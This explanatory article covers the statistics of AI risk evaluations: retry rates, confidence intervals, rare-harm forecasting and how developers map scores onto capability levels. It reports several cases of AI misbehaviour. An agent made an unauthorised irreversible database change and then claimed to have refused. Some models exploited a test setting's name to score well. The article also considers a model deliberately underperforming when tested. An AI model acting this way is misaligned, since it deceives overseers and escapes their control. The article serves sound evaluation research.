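The gap arises because some tasks are easy for Sol and others are nearly impossible. Suppose Sol succeeds 81% of the time on 69% of the tasks and never succeeds on the rest. It would then solve 56% of all tasks in one attempt and 69% within four, almost exactly as observed. A few retries would solve nearly all of the easier tasks, but more retries wouldn't help with the rest.

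Results for the different types of program support this explanation. The table combines the figures that Spence and colleagues report for each programming language. The last column shows the success rate expected over four attempts if all tasks of a given type were equally hard.

| Type of program | Tasks | Solved in one attempt | Solved within four | Prediction for four if tasks were equally hard |
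|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network protocols | 64 | 94.1% | 100% | Practically 100% |
| File formats | 64 | 93.8% | 100% | Practically 100% |
| Firmware | 6 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 99.9% |
| Malware | 64 | 20.3% | 48.4% | 59.7% |
| Games | 64 | 12.5% | 25.0% | 41.4% |
| All | 262 | 55.8% | 68.7% | 96.2% |

Compounding the success rate for each type of task separately and then combining the results gives 76%, which is much closer to the true figure than 96% is. It is still too high because success rates also differ among tasks of the same type. Among the games, Sol's success rate in a single attempt was 25% for programs written in C and under 2% for those written in Rust.

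Variation in success rates between tasks raises the chance that every attempt succeeds. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt. If that were its success rate on every task, it would have succeeded in all four attempts on about 60% of them. It actually did so on 191 of the 262 tasks, or 73%. It solved another 69 in one to three of the four attempts and failed the remaining two every time.

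Astra's reported pass@4 score of 99.2% matches the share of tasks that it solved at least once in four trials (260 of 262). OpenAI's system card describes pass@4 as the maximum accuracy that any of the four trials achieved, which could otherwise be read as the score of the best complete run.

Results for one and four attempts are not enough to predict the result after 100, because four attempts per task are far too few to distinguish a 0% success rate from a 1% success rate. In the mixture above, Sol never succeeds on the hard tasks, so its score would stay at 69% however often it tried. But the published figures fit another mixture equally well, in which Sol succeeds 82% of the time on 67.5% of the tasks and 1% of the time on the rest. It would then solve 88% of the tasks within 100 attempts at each.

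Compounding the average success rate is correct for an attacker who would be satisfied with any of the 262 programs and picks one at random for each attempt. That attacker would have a 56% chance of success each time and a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts. The calculation does not apply to someone who needs to analyze one particular program, because they cannot switch to an easier one.

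The same distinction matters for ordinary AI agents. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which advises the US standards agency, points out that of two agents with equal accuracy, one may fail on the same tasks every time and the other on different tasks in each run. It describes consistent failures as easier to handle, because developers can identify and fix them. In a misuse test, consistent failures are also the ones an attacker cannot overcome by retrying. The comment recommends running each task several times and reporting how much the results vary.

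### Damage that a single run misses

When every run must be free of damage, testers are looking for an event that may not occur in most runs. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, measured how often a single test run would miss it. Nine models acted as agents in simulated customer-service and IT systems, in 2,128 runs overall. Each run started with a fresh copy of the database. Software then compared the database with its original state and recorded damage if the agent had made an irreversible change outside its task. In one of the 20 tasks, for example, the agent was supposed to stop before making a change that required a board's approval.

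In 12 of 16 runs on the approval task, Llama 3.3 70B made the change but reported that it had refused. Comparing databases caught the damage, whereas a grader who read only the agent's account would have recorded safe refusals.

No model caused damage in every run of any task, and the highest rate was 12 of 16 runs. During the test's development, 13 combinations of model and task produced damage, but on average 80% of a combination's runs caused none. A tester who ran each combination once would therefore have missed the damage in most cases.

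Khurdi then ran three models that had not been used to develop the test. The average miss rate was 57.5%, but only five combinations produced damage, fewer than the minimum of eight that Khurdi had set in advance. Khurdi therefore reports the result as underpowered and does not count it as confirmation. The average miss rate also depends on the weighting, and is 49.4% if combinations with more damaging runs get more weight.

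In a further set of runs, which Khurdi classed as exploratory, Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage in 5 of 32 runs of the approval task. At that rate, 15.6%, there is an 84% chance of seeing no damage in one run, a 43% chance in five runs, and an 18% chance in ten. A tester would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the damage at least once. This number is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the damage rate is 5.3% to 32.8%. At the upper end, 8 runs would be enough, and at the lower end, the tester would need about 55.

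Opus completed the task correctly in the other 27 runs, so it would pass at a threshold of 50% or 80%. But a company that gave it ten such tasks would have only an 18% chance of avoiding any damage.

The 80% miss rate is not an estimate for everyday work. Khurdi designed the tasks so that damage would often be neither very rare nor certain, because otherwise the study could not have shown whether damage varied from run to run. The average also tends to exclude combinations where damage is rare, because a combination counted only if damage appeared in at least one of eight runs. A single run would miss the damage in those combinations even more often.

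### Forecasting behavior too rare to appear in a test

Eighteen runs are feasible, but some harmful behavior is far too rare to show up reliably in so few. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million queries, testers need about three million queries for a 95% chance of seeing it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such behavior from much smaller samples.

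A query that usually produces a refusal can still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability. If users send n different queries, the probability of at least one harmful answer is:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

This is the pass@k formula with a separate rate for each query. The queries with the highest elicitation probabilities often account for much of the risk, but a small test may not include any of them. The researchers therefore estimate the top of the range by extrapolation:

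1. They measure the elicitation probabilities of a few hundred or a thousand queries and keep the ten highest.
2. They convert each of these into a score, −log(−log p).
3. They fit a straight line that relates the scores to the logarithm of the number of queries. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as the worst flood in a century, gives reasons to expect a line of this kind.
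4. They extend the line to find the highest elicitation probability to expect among many more queries.

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues requested instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 queries, and came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. They also used 1,000 queries to forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer in deployments of up to 500,000 queries. These forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

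An error of that size is too large for a precise estimate of risk, but the forecast is still more informative than a report of no failures in 1,000 queries. The experiments also showed that the overall risk can be high even when no single query is especially dangerous. For example, if each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

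The method has not yet been tested under realistic conditions. In most of the experiments, the researchers measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, because this takes much less work than generating many answers and checking whether they are useful. The queries in the small and large samples came from the same source, and the simulated attackers did not learn from refusals as real attackers do. A real attacker's later queries may therefore be more effective than any in the sample.

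In 2026, OpenAI took a more direct approach and simulated how a new model, GPT-6 Sol, would handle coding tasks from OpenAI staff. The model received 42 flags for misaligned behavior at severity level 3 or above in 50,319 tasks, or about one per 1,200 tasks. OpenAI describes this prevalence as very low, but at that rate there is a 57% chance of at least one flag in 1,000 tasks, and a million tasks would produce about 835 flags. A simulation of this size can measure such a rate without extrapolation, but it would probably miss behavior that occurs once in a million tasks.

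### What limits an attacker's retries

In the tests that Spence and colleagues ran under public conditions, GPT-5.6 Sol cost an average of $42.50 per attempt. At that price, the 149 attempts needed for a task with a 2% success rate would cost about $6,300, and the 2,995 needed for a task with a 0.1% success rate would cost about $127,000. The larger sum would deter most individuals but not a criminal group expecting to steal millions.

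Longer attempts can be a better use of money than more attempts. At medium reasoning effort, Sol solved 8.8% of the SRE-Bench tasks within four attempts, using about 116,000 output tokens per task in total. At the second-highest setting, it solved 41.2% in a single attempt, using about 143,000 tokens per task. A test that only repeats short attempts can therefore understate what an attacker could achieve on a similar budget. But spending more does not always help. In Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), which reports single attempts, the most expensive runs were mostly on protected programs that the agent never solved.

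An attacker may be caught before making 149 attempts. Suppose the provider has a 10% chance of noticing and permanently stopping the attacker after each failure. With a 2% success rate per attempt, the attacker's chance of succeeding before being stopped is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10), or 17%, even if they are willing to continue indefinitely. If the chance of detection is only 1% per failure, the attacker's chance of success rises to 67%.

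OpenAI relies on this effect in biology. It expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help with several steps, so refusals, blocks and bans can seriously hinder the attacker even if one harmful answer gets through. The protection is weaker against someone who can keep opening new accounts, and it does not apply to a model that attackers can download and run themselves.

Retries help less when they fail for the same reason, just as alternative routes help less when they rely on the same trick. If there is a 50% chance that a company has fixed the weakness an attacker wants to use, the attacker's overall chance of success can't exceed 50%, no matter how many attempts they make.

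Correlation between test runs can also mislead testers. Setting a model to choose the most probable next token every time makes repeated runs much more alike, and ten nearly identical runs provide little more information than one. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues report in *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) that tests of this kind underestimate rare harmful outputs, which appear only when testers sample many responses and vary the prompts.

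Attempts can also depend on each other in a way that helps the attacker. Someone who learns from each failure may be more likely to succeed on the tenth attempt than on the first, in which case compounding the initial success rate would understate the risk.

An attacker benefits from a correct answer only if they can tell it is correct. In SRE-Bench, a private grader checks every answer. GPT-6 Astra gave both correct and incorrect answers on 69 of the 262 tasks. At least one of its four answers was correct on 99.2% of tasks, but someone who picked one of the four at random would be right 88.0% of the time, the same as with a single attempt. Spence and colleagues did not test whether the model could pick out its own correct answers.

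How much repeated attempts raise the risk depends on how easily the attacker can check each result. An attacker can usually tell whether an attempt to break into a server worked, so pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is a reasonable measure. Someone with ten protocols for producing a virus might need weeks of laboratory work to test each one, so the success rate of a single attempt may be closer to the real risk. Ease of checking doesn't matter for accidental damage, because an agent that deletes the wrong records causes a loss whether or not anyone notices.

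## How certain is a verdict that rests on a few runs?

The calculations so far treated success rates as known. In practice, testers estimate them from a few runs, and the estimates can be far off. If a test uses ten runs of a task and a 50% cut-off, a model with a true success rate of 45% should fail, but it has a 49.6% chance of succeeding at least five times and passing. A model with a true rate of 55% has a 26% chance of failing.

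More runs reduce the testers' uncertainty about a model's success rate, but they don't make the model less random. A model that succeeds 45% of the time will keep doing so however many times it is tested. The chance of a mistaken pass falls to 18% with 100 runs and to 5% with about 280.

Noise also affects the number of tasks that count as passed. A model with a true success rate of 45% on each of ten tasks would get a count of 0 if testers knew the rates exactly. With ten runs per task, the average count is about 5. With 100 runs per task it is 1.8, and with 1,000 it is almost always 0. The same model therefore looks safer when testers run each task more times.

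### Intervals for ten runs

A 95% confidence interval is a range of true success rates compatible with a result. For three successes in ten runs, the exact interval is 7% to 65%. A model with a true success rate of 7% would get three or more successes only 2.5% of the time, and a model with a rate of 65% would get three or fewer just as rarely.

| Successes in ten runs | Usual approximation | Exact interval | Bayesian interval |
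|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 31% | 0.2% to 28% |
| 3 | 2% to 58% | 7% to 65% | 11% to 61% |
| 6 | 30% to 90% | 26% to 88% | 31% to 83% |

The usual approximate 95% interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n for an observed rate p over n runs. After ten failures in ten runs, this interval has zero width, as if the model could never succeed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that such intervals are often too narrow. Even with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They consider the exact interval somewhat too wide and prefer either the Wilson interval, which is a better approximation, or a Bayesian one. The Bayesian intervals in the table are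 calculated by treating every success rate as equally likely at first, then updating on the ten results.

UK AISI recorded three successes in ten runs for an older version of Claude Mythos Preview on its simulated corporate network, and six in ten for a newer one. The newer version may well be better, but these runs are weak evidence of it. If the two versions were equally able, nine successes in 20 runs would split at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, testers would need about 40 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

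### What "not observed" can support

If a model fails in all n runs, the rule of three puts the upper limit for its success rate at about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The rule comes from finding the rate at which n failures in a row would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, so p is about 3/n. After 100 failures the limit is 3%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%. The approximation is good for more than about 30 runs. For ten runs it gives 30%, while solving the equation exactly gives 26%. (The 31% in the table is higher because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance at its upper end.)

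The true rate may be far below the limit. Drug regulators require the rule for side effects that no trial participant had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make some of these effects look more common than they are. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. The same questions apply to a report that a model "did not demonstrate" an ability. Ten failures in ten runs show only that the success rate under the test conditions is probably below about 30%, so the model may still have the ability.

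Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of a widely used public test, and the question is whether its true rate of harmful answers is 1% or 0.5%. The clean result multiplies the odds in favor of the lower rate by about 14. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, it multiplies the odds by only 1.3, because a model with either rate would probably have produced a clean result. Even 100,000 clean answers cannot double the odds if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the lower rate is half that.

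In Kaur's view, such tests can provide good evidence about common harms, but evidence about very rare ones has to come from elsewhere. A single harmful answer does not always count against a model. If the model's rate of harmful answers is either 1% or 0.5%, one harmful answer in 520 favors the lower rate, since a model at 1% would have produced about five. The answer still shows that the model can produce harmful output.

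### Why related questions count for less

All of these formulas assume that results are independent, but test questions often come in groups, such as several questions about one text or several exercises built around one server. A model that misunderstands a text may get every question about it wrong, so the tenth question about that text adds much less information than a question about a new text.

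Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended that AI researchers use clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences, to account for questions that come in groups. For every pair of questions in the same group, the calculation multiplies one question's deviation from the average score by the other's. It then sums these products, divides by the square of the number of questions, and adds the result to the ordinary squared standard error. If scores within a group tend to be high or low together, the added term is positive and the standard error grows. If scores within each group always agree and the groups are equal in size, each group counts as one observation.

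Miller applied the method to results from Anthropic's models on three public tests. The last column shows how many independent questions would give the same precision.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | About 1,000 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | About 2,800 |
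| MGSM (math in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | About 700 |

Repeated runs of one task also form a group. In the invented 40-task cybersecurity test, the model made 400 attempts and had an average success rate of 33%. Treating the attempts as independent gives an interval of 28% to 38%. Grouping the attempts by task widens it to 22% to 44%, about what 70 independent attempts would give.

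The correction needs a reasonable number of groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered standard errors were still too small for small tests, and only a Bayesian model of the groups gave intervals of the right width at every test size.

### The tasks in the test and the tasks outside it

Whether 22% to 44% is the right interval depends on what the tester wants to know. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a test's fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the similar questions the test could have included. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the paper in February 2026 as AI 800-3.

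For benchmark accuracy, the only uncertainty is that the model may do better or worse when it repeats the same tasks, so the interval for the 40-task test is about 30% to 36%. For generalized accuracy, the interval is wider, at 22% to 44%, because the testers might also have happened to choose unusually easy or hard tasks. Treating all 400 attempts as independent gives an interval of 28% to 38%, which is wrong for both purposes.

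Running the same tasks more often does little to improve an estimate of generalized accuracy. In this example, going from 10 to 100 runs per task narrows the margin of error only from about 11.1 to 10.7 percentage points. Using 160 tasks instead of 40, with ten runs each, halves the margin.

Keller and colleagues also recommend a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, it assumes that the log-odds of a correct answer equal the AI model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and that the difficulties follow a bell curve. Software estimates the abilities and difficulties together from all the results. This method requires more assumptions than averaging, but testers can check some of them against the data.

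They applied it to 22 leading language models on three tests: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in many languages). NIST's *New Report* shows the comparison for GPQA-Diamond, where the estimated accuracies were nearly the same across methods but the intervals differed in width. For generalized accuracy, the mixed model gave the narrowest intervals and simple averaging the widest. For benchmark accuracy, the intervals from simple averaging were much wider than necessary. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

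The mixed model can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of AI models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, their results were more consistent when they repeated the same question, but their success rates varied more from question to question. A pass mark of 80% would give both topics the same verdict, although retrying would help more with the logic questions.

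Generalized accuracy is usually the more relevant figure for dangerous capabilities, because attackers choose their own targets. But testers often choose tasks deliberately rather than at random, so the real uncertainty may be greater than even the wider interval suggests.

### Sharing information between tasks

One agent task can cost hundreds of dollars, so UK AISI developed a related method for tests with very few runs. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a threshold set at 25% correct. Few people would regard a score of 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as dangerous, but if a report omits uncertainty, readers have no other way to decide. The paper proposes replacing the single score with a probability distribution over the model's true performance.

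HiBayES uses hierarchical Bayesian modeling, which arranges the data in levels, such as runs within tasks, tasks within subjects, and subjects within a model's overall ability. It pulls each estimate toward the average for its group, most strongly when there is little data. Suppose similar tasks have an average success rate of 60%, and the method gives that average the weight of ten runs. A task with no successes in two runs gets an estimate of (0 + 6)/(2 + 10), or 50%. After 100 runs without a success, the estimate is 5.5%.

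In one HiBayES example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Averaging all the answers gives 78%, mainly because there were more reasoning questions. HiBayES instead estimated overall performance as midway between the two scores, with an interval wide enough to include both.

They also analyzed 11,650 attempts at 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general-purpose agents. On most tasks the models either always succeeded or always failed, so rounding loses less information on a test like this than on the banking tasks discussed earlier. A version of the method that gave each task its own success rate fitted these results better than one that did not.

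However, one of the paper's decision rules is unsafe. Under this rule, two models count as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. A model tested only a few times has a very wide interval, so it could count as equivalent to models with quite different abilities.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) applied HiBayES to agent tests of data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity. The best-fitting statistical model included the effects of tools, prompts, temperature (which sets how random the AI model's outputs are) and the number of tokens. Other researchers use Bayesian estimates to decide how many runs to do and which prompts to run. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends adding runs until the intervals are as narrow as the tester needs. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) assigns each new run to the prompt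 whose outcome is least certain. With a 50% cut-off, a task that has failed ten out of ten runs then needs few more, which leaves more runs for a task that has succeeded in five out of ten.

### Reporting the probability that the rate exceeds a threshold

A tester can use a Bayesian estimate to replace a verdict with the probability that the true success rate is above the threshold. If every rate is equally likely beforehand, then after s successes and f failures the rate follows a beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and f + 1. The probability is the area under the distribution's curve to the right of the threshold, which ordinary statistical software can calculate in one line of code.

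| Successes in ten runs | Probability that the rate exceeds 10% | Exceeds 25% | Exceeds 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 4% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 98% | 71% | 11% |
| 6 | Practically 100% | 99% | 73% |

At a 50% threshold, a model that succeeds in three of ten runs would normally fail, and one that succeeds in six would pass. The table instead gives the probability that each model's true success rate is above the threshold, which is 11% for the first and 73% for the second. At a 10% threshold, even a model with no successes in ten runs has a 31% chance of being above it.

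*Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) uses the same idea to decide whether software can land an aircraft or spacecraft safely at least 95% of the time. If all success rates are considered equally likely before testing, 20 safe landings out of 20 give only a 66% probability that the software meets the requirement. It takes 58 safe landings in a row to raise that probability to 95%.

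A developer still has to decide what probability is high enough to act on, which depends on how bad each mistake would be. If missing a dangerous model would be nine times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards, the developer should add them whenever the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 10%. On a test with a 50% threshold, three successes in ten runs would then be enough to justify safeguards, even though the observed rate is only 30%.

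The result also depends on the starting assumption. If the tester begins with a curve that averages 10% and counts as much as ten earlier runs, the probability that the rate exceeds 10% after ten failures is 14% instead of 31%. After 100 failures, the probability is below 0.01% under either assumption. Testers with few runs should therefore state their assumption and publish the raw counts, so that readers can try others.

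### Many thresholds at once

The more thresholds a developer checks, the more likely a model is to cross at least one by chance. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so each of the 20 may have only a 0.25% chance of a false alarm. A less strict method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of alarms that are false. *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) uses this procedure when checking many combinations of model and topic for unusual scores.

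These corrections cause more missed crossings, which may be the more serious error in a danger test. Suppose a developer declares that a model has crossed a 50% threshold only if a model with a true success rate of exactly 50% would have at most a 5% chance of scoring at least as high. With ten runs, this requires nine successes, and a model with a true rate of 80% would fall short 62% of the time. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests, the same model would need ten successes out of ten and fall short 89% of the time.

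The developer could instead presume that the model is above every threshold until the results show otherwise. Clearing the model, meaning declaring it below all 20 thresholds, would then require strong evidence on each test. This rule needs no correction for multiple tests, because a model above even one threshold would have at most a 5% chance of being cleared. But it produces many false alarms when there are few runs. With ten runs per test, a model would be cleared only if it succeeded at most once on each test, and a model with a true success rate of only 10% would almost never meet that limit on all 20. With 30 runs per test, the same model would be cleared more than 99% of the time.

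Luettgau and colleagues say that HiBayES needs no correction because it estimates everything together. Pulling extreme results toward the average reduces false alarms, but it can also hide a real exception, such as one dangerous task that the model does well among many it does badly. Testers should check such tasks separately.

### Errors that more runs do not reduce

All of these methods deal with sampling error, which shrinks as the number of runs or tasks grows. Poor elicitation biases every run in the same direction, so more runs don't remove the error. Suppose a model can solve a task 60% of the time when it tries but refuses 40% of the time, and the grader records refusals as failures. The observed success rate will be about 36%. After 10,000 runs, the 95% interval will be about 35% to 37%, which excludes the model's real ability of 60%.

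More runs don't remove grading errors either. According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), researchers often calculate statistics directly from the scores that another AI model assigns, without correcting for that model's mistakes. If the grading model misses one success in five, more runs will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate.

A test can also measure the wrong thing. Besides enough data, Kaur requires that test inputs resemble real use and that good results carry over to situations outside the test. A hundred runs of the virology test that OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra would give a precise score on its questions, but would not show how much the model helps someone in a laboratory.

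Better elicitation can provide more evidence than a larger sample. In an example from Kaur, a team of testers would get harmful help from 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of safe ones. If one attempt fails, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. A fixed set of prompts that draws harmful answers 0.1% of the time from a dangerous model and 0.05% from a safe one would need about 4,400 clean answers to provide as much evidence. The team's success rate against safe models matters as much as its rate against dangerous ones, because if both were 90%, a failed attempt would provide no evidence.

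Statistical models can estimate the effects of elicitation settings that testers have varied, such as the tools and prompts in the agent study, but not of techniques that nobody has tried. They also help little if an AI model recognizes that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms. Its results would then reflect a single decision to hold back, so testers might learn no more about its ability from a thousand runs than from ten.

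## How do AI developers get from test scores to a risk level?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google leave the final decision about a model's capability level to human judgment, and the weight they give to thresholds varies widely, even within one company. When OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra, it cited how many thresholds the model had crossed for biology but relied heavily on a few expert-supervised demonstrations for cybersecurity. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 was below a biological capability level even though the model had passed a benchmark on both automated tests for that level.

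### Three biological tests out of four

OpenAI's "High" level in biology means a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. OpenAI expects practical laboratory skill to be one of the main obstacles for a novice. The four evaluations for this level therefore test whether a model can work out why an experiment failed, or supply know-how that experts rarely write down.

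| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Refusal-adjusted score | Score on questions it did not refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% | 60% |
| Published laboratory protocols (108 questions) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% | 43% |
| Tacit knowledge (60 questions) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% | 86% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% | 57% |

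Astra is above two of the four thresholds before the refusal adjustment and above three after it. OpenAI makes the adjustment by counting as successes all the questions that the model refused or deliberately answered only in part. This gives an upper limit on what the model knows. The last column is a less generous alternative, calculated from OpenAI's figures, that leaves out the refused questions. It assumes that the grader marked every refusal as wrong.

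The adjustment changes the pass-fail result only on the tacit-knowledge test. Astra's scores there correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. The threshold was 48 correct answers, so Astra would have had to answer 10 of the 16 refused questions correctly to reach it. It got 38 of the other 44 questions right, or 86%, which suggests that it probably could have done so, unless the refused questions were much harder than the rest.

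Refusals varied widely when SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, examined Astra's successor. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with some safeguards switched off rarely refused requests in a test about evading the screening of DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. A score not adjusted for refusals would have dropped to zero, even if the model's ability had stayed the same.

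For its more dangerous biological level, OpenAI also tests a helpful-only model, which doesn't always score higher than the ordinary version. On one test of protein function, the helpful-only version of Astra scored 0.35, the ordinary version scored 0.40, and OpenAI used the higher figure.

OpenAI describes the High rating as a precaution that laboratory studies might later overturn. It does not say how many crossed thresholds would have been enough for that rating, so readers can't tell whether the refusal adjustment, which raised the count from two to three, affected the decision.

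The count also doesn't reflect how far Astra was from each threshold. Its adjusted score is twice the threshold on the virology questions and ten percentage points above the threshold on the tacit-knowledge test, but each test adds one to the count. The result also covers chemical weapons, because OpenAI uses the biological tests as indicators for both, on the grounds that biological threats are potentially more severe.

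### Where the thresholds come from

For three of the four High tests, OpenAI sets the threshold at about the 80th percentile of experts, a score that about four in five experts do not exceed. On the virology questions, 36 experts averaged 22.1%, and the expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%, which OpenAI rounded to 31%. The tacit-knowledge test has a stricter threshold, which is the score someone would get by giving the experts' most common answer to every question. A group's most common answers are usually better than a typical member's.

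These thresholds are estimates too. The threshold for unpublished protocols comes from 12 experts. If OpenAI had drawn them at random from all qualified scientists, there would be a 7% chance (0.8 to the twelfth power) that all 12 were below the true 80th percentile, which would make the threshold too low. For the test on published protocols, which 19 scientists took, the chance would be 1.4%.

The next level, "Critical", covers models that could help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat, or complete the whole process without human help. Human scores are a less useful guide at this level, and OpenAI relied mainly on expert opinion instead. In all four tests, the model must predict the results of biological experiments.

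| What the model predicts | Indicative threshold | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly of a virus used in gene therapy | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| Effects of mutations on a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Entry of viruses into animal cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Astra crossed none of the four thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. Three of the tests are new, and OpenAI says their thresholds were difficult to set and calls the results preliminary. It consulted 14 outside experts and, for the test of viral evolution, also used a statistical baseline. A count of 0 out of 4 therefore sounds more definite than the thresholds behind it. It also doesn't show that Astra was fairly close to the threshold on the first test but far from it on the third.

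Two developers can reach opposite verdicts on the same score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 uses the same SecureBio virology questions as OpenAI, but sets the threshold at the experts' average of 22.1%, while OpenAI sets it at 31%. A model that scored 25% would exceed Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. The difference doesn't affect current models, which score well above both thresholds.

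The choice of threshold matters more for the gene-therapy virus. Both companies use tests from Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, and compare their models with ESM-2, a freely available AI model for proteins. ESM-2 scores 0.288 on OpenAI's version, less than half of OpenAI's threshold of 0.600. Anthropic's benchmark only requires a model to do better than ESM-2, which Mythos 5.1 did. Astra fell short of OpenAI's threshold, but would have passed easily if OpenAI had also required only a better score than ESM-2's. The two companies' scores are not comparable, because the tests provide different data and use different measures of accuracy.

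### What retiring a test does to the count

Developers retire saturated tests, on which strong models score so well that the test no longer distinguishes between them. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its High tests, one on tacit knowledge and one on unpublished protocols. Astra crossed the threshold on both. Without them, its count would fall from three out of four to one out of two, even though the model would be the same.

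Replacing easy tests with harder ones tends to lower the number of tests passed, even as models become more capable. In cybersecurity, OpenAI has dropped both automated tests it used for the High level because they were saturated. Anthropic no longer runs its older automated tests of AI research, and recent models have beaten the best human results on many of them. The harder tests are more informative, but a reader who compares the share of tests passed across reports could mistake the change of tests for a fall in ability.

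Developers may retire a test for reasons other than saturation. OpenAI is replacing two older tests for the Critical biological level because it no longer trusts what they measure. In one, the model had to choose which proteins in a set of five would bind to a target, without being told that exactly one would. Some interim versions of the model inferred this from a software setting whose name contained "single_true". The other test used an AI model's predictions to grade DNA designs, so a high score could mean that Astra had learned to imitate the grader's mistakes.

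Astra was far below the threshold on both retired tests. Replacing them with three new tests changed its record at the Critical level from 0 out of 3 to 0 out of 4. The evidence improved because the tests are better, not because there are more of them, although a longer list of failed tests may look more reassuring.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, distinguishes more clearly between tests with different purposes. In each area of danger, it separates the tests OpenAI used to assess a capability level from "additional informational assessments". It also describes some new biological tests as exploratory. In one, which Turner (2026) quotes in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, the model estimates the probability that each of 21 experiments with unpublished results supports a given hypothesis. Such a test can show what a model can do before anyone has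 agreed on a threshold.

### When the verdict departs from the count

Anthropic defines two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model at the lower level, CB-1, could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. A model at the higher level, CB-2, could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new one.

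For the lower level, Anthropic compares the model with what it calls benchmarks of notable capability.

| Test for CB-1 | Benchmark | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| First long virology task | Above 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Second long virology task | Above 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Virology questions | At least 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Evading the screening of DNA orders | Full success on all 10 targets | 1 of 10 |

The model passed the first task by only 0.01, and small changes to a test can shift scores by more than that. When Anthropic updated the software for the virology questions, two earlier models switched order. Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55, and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, although Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful.

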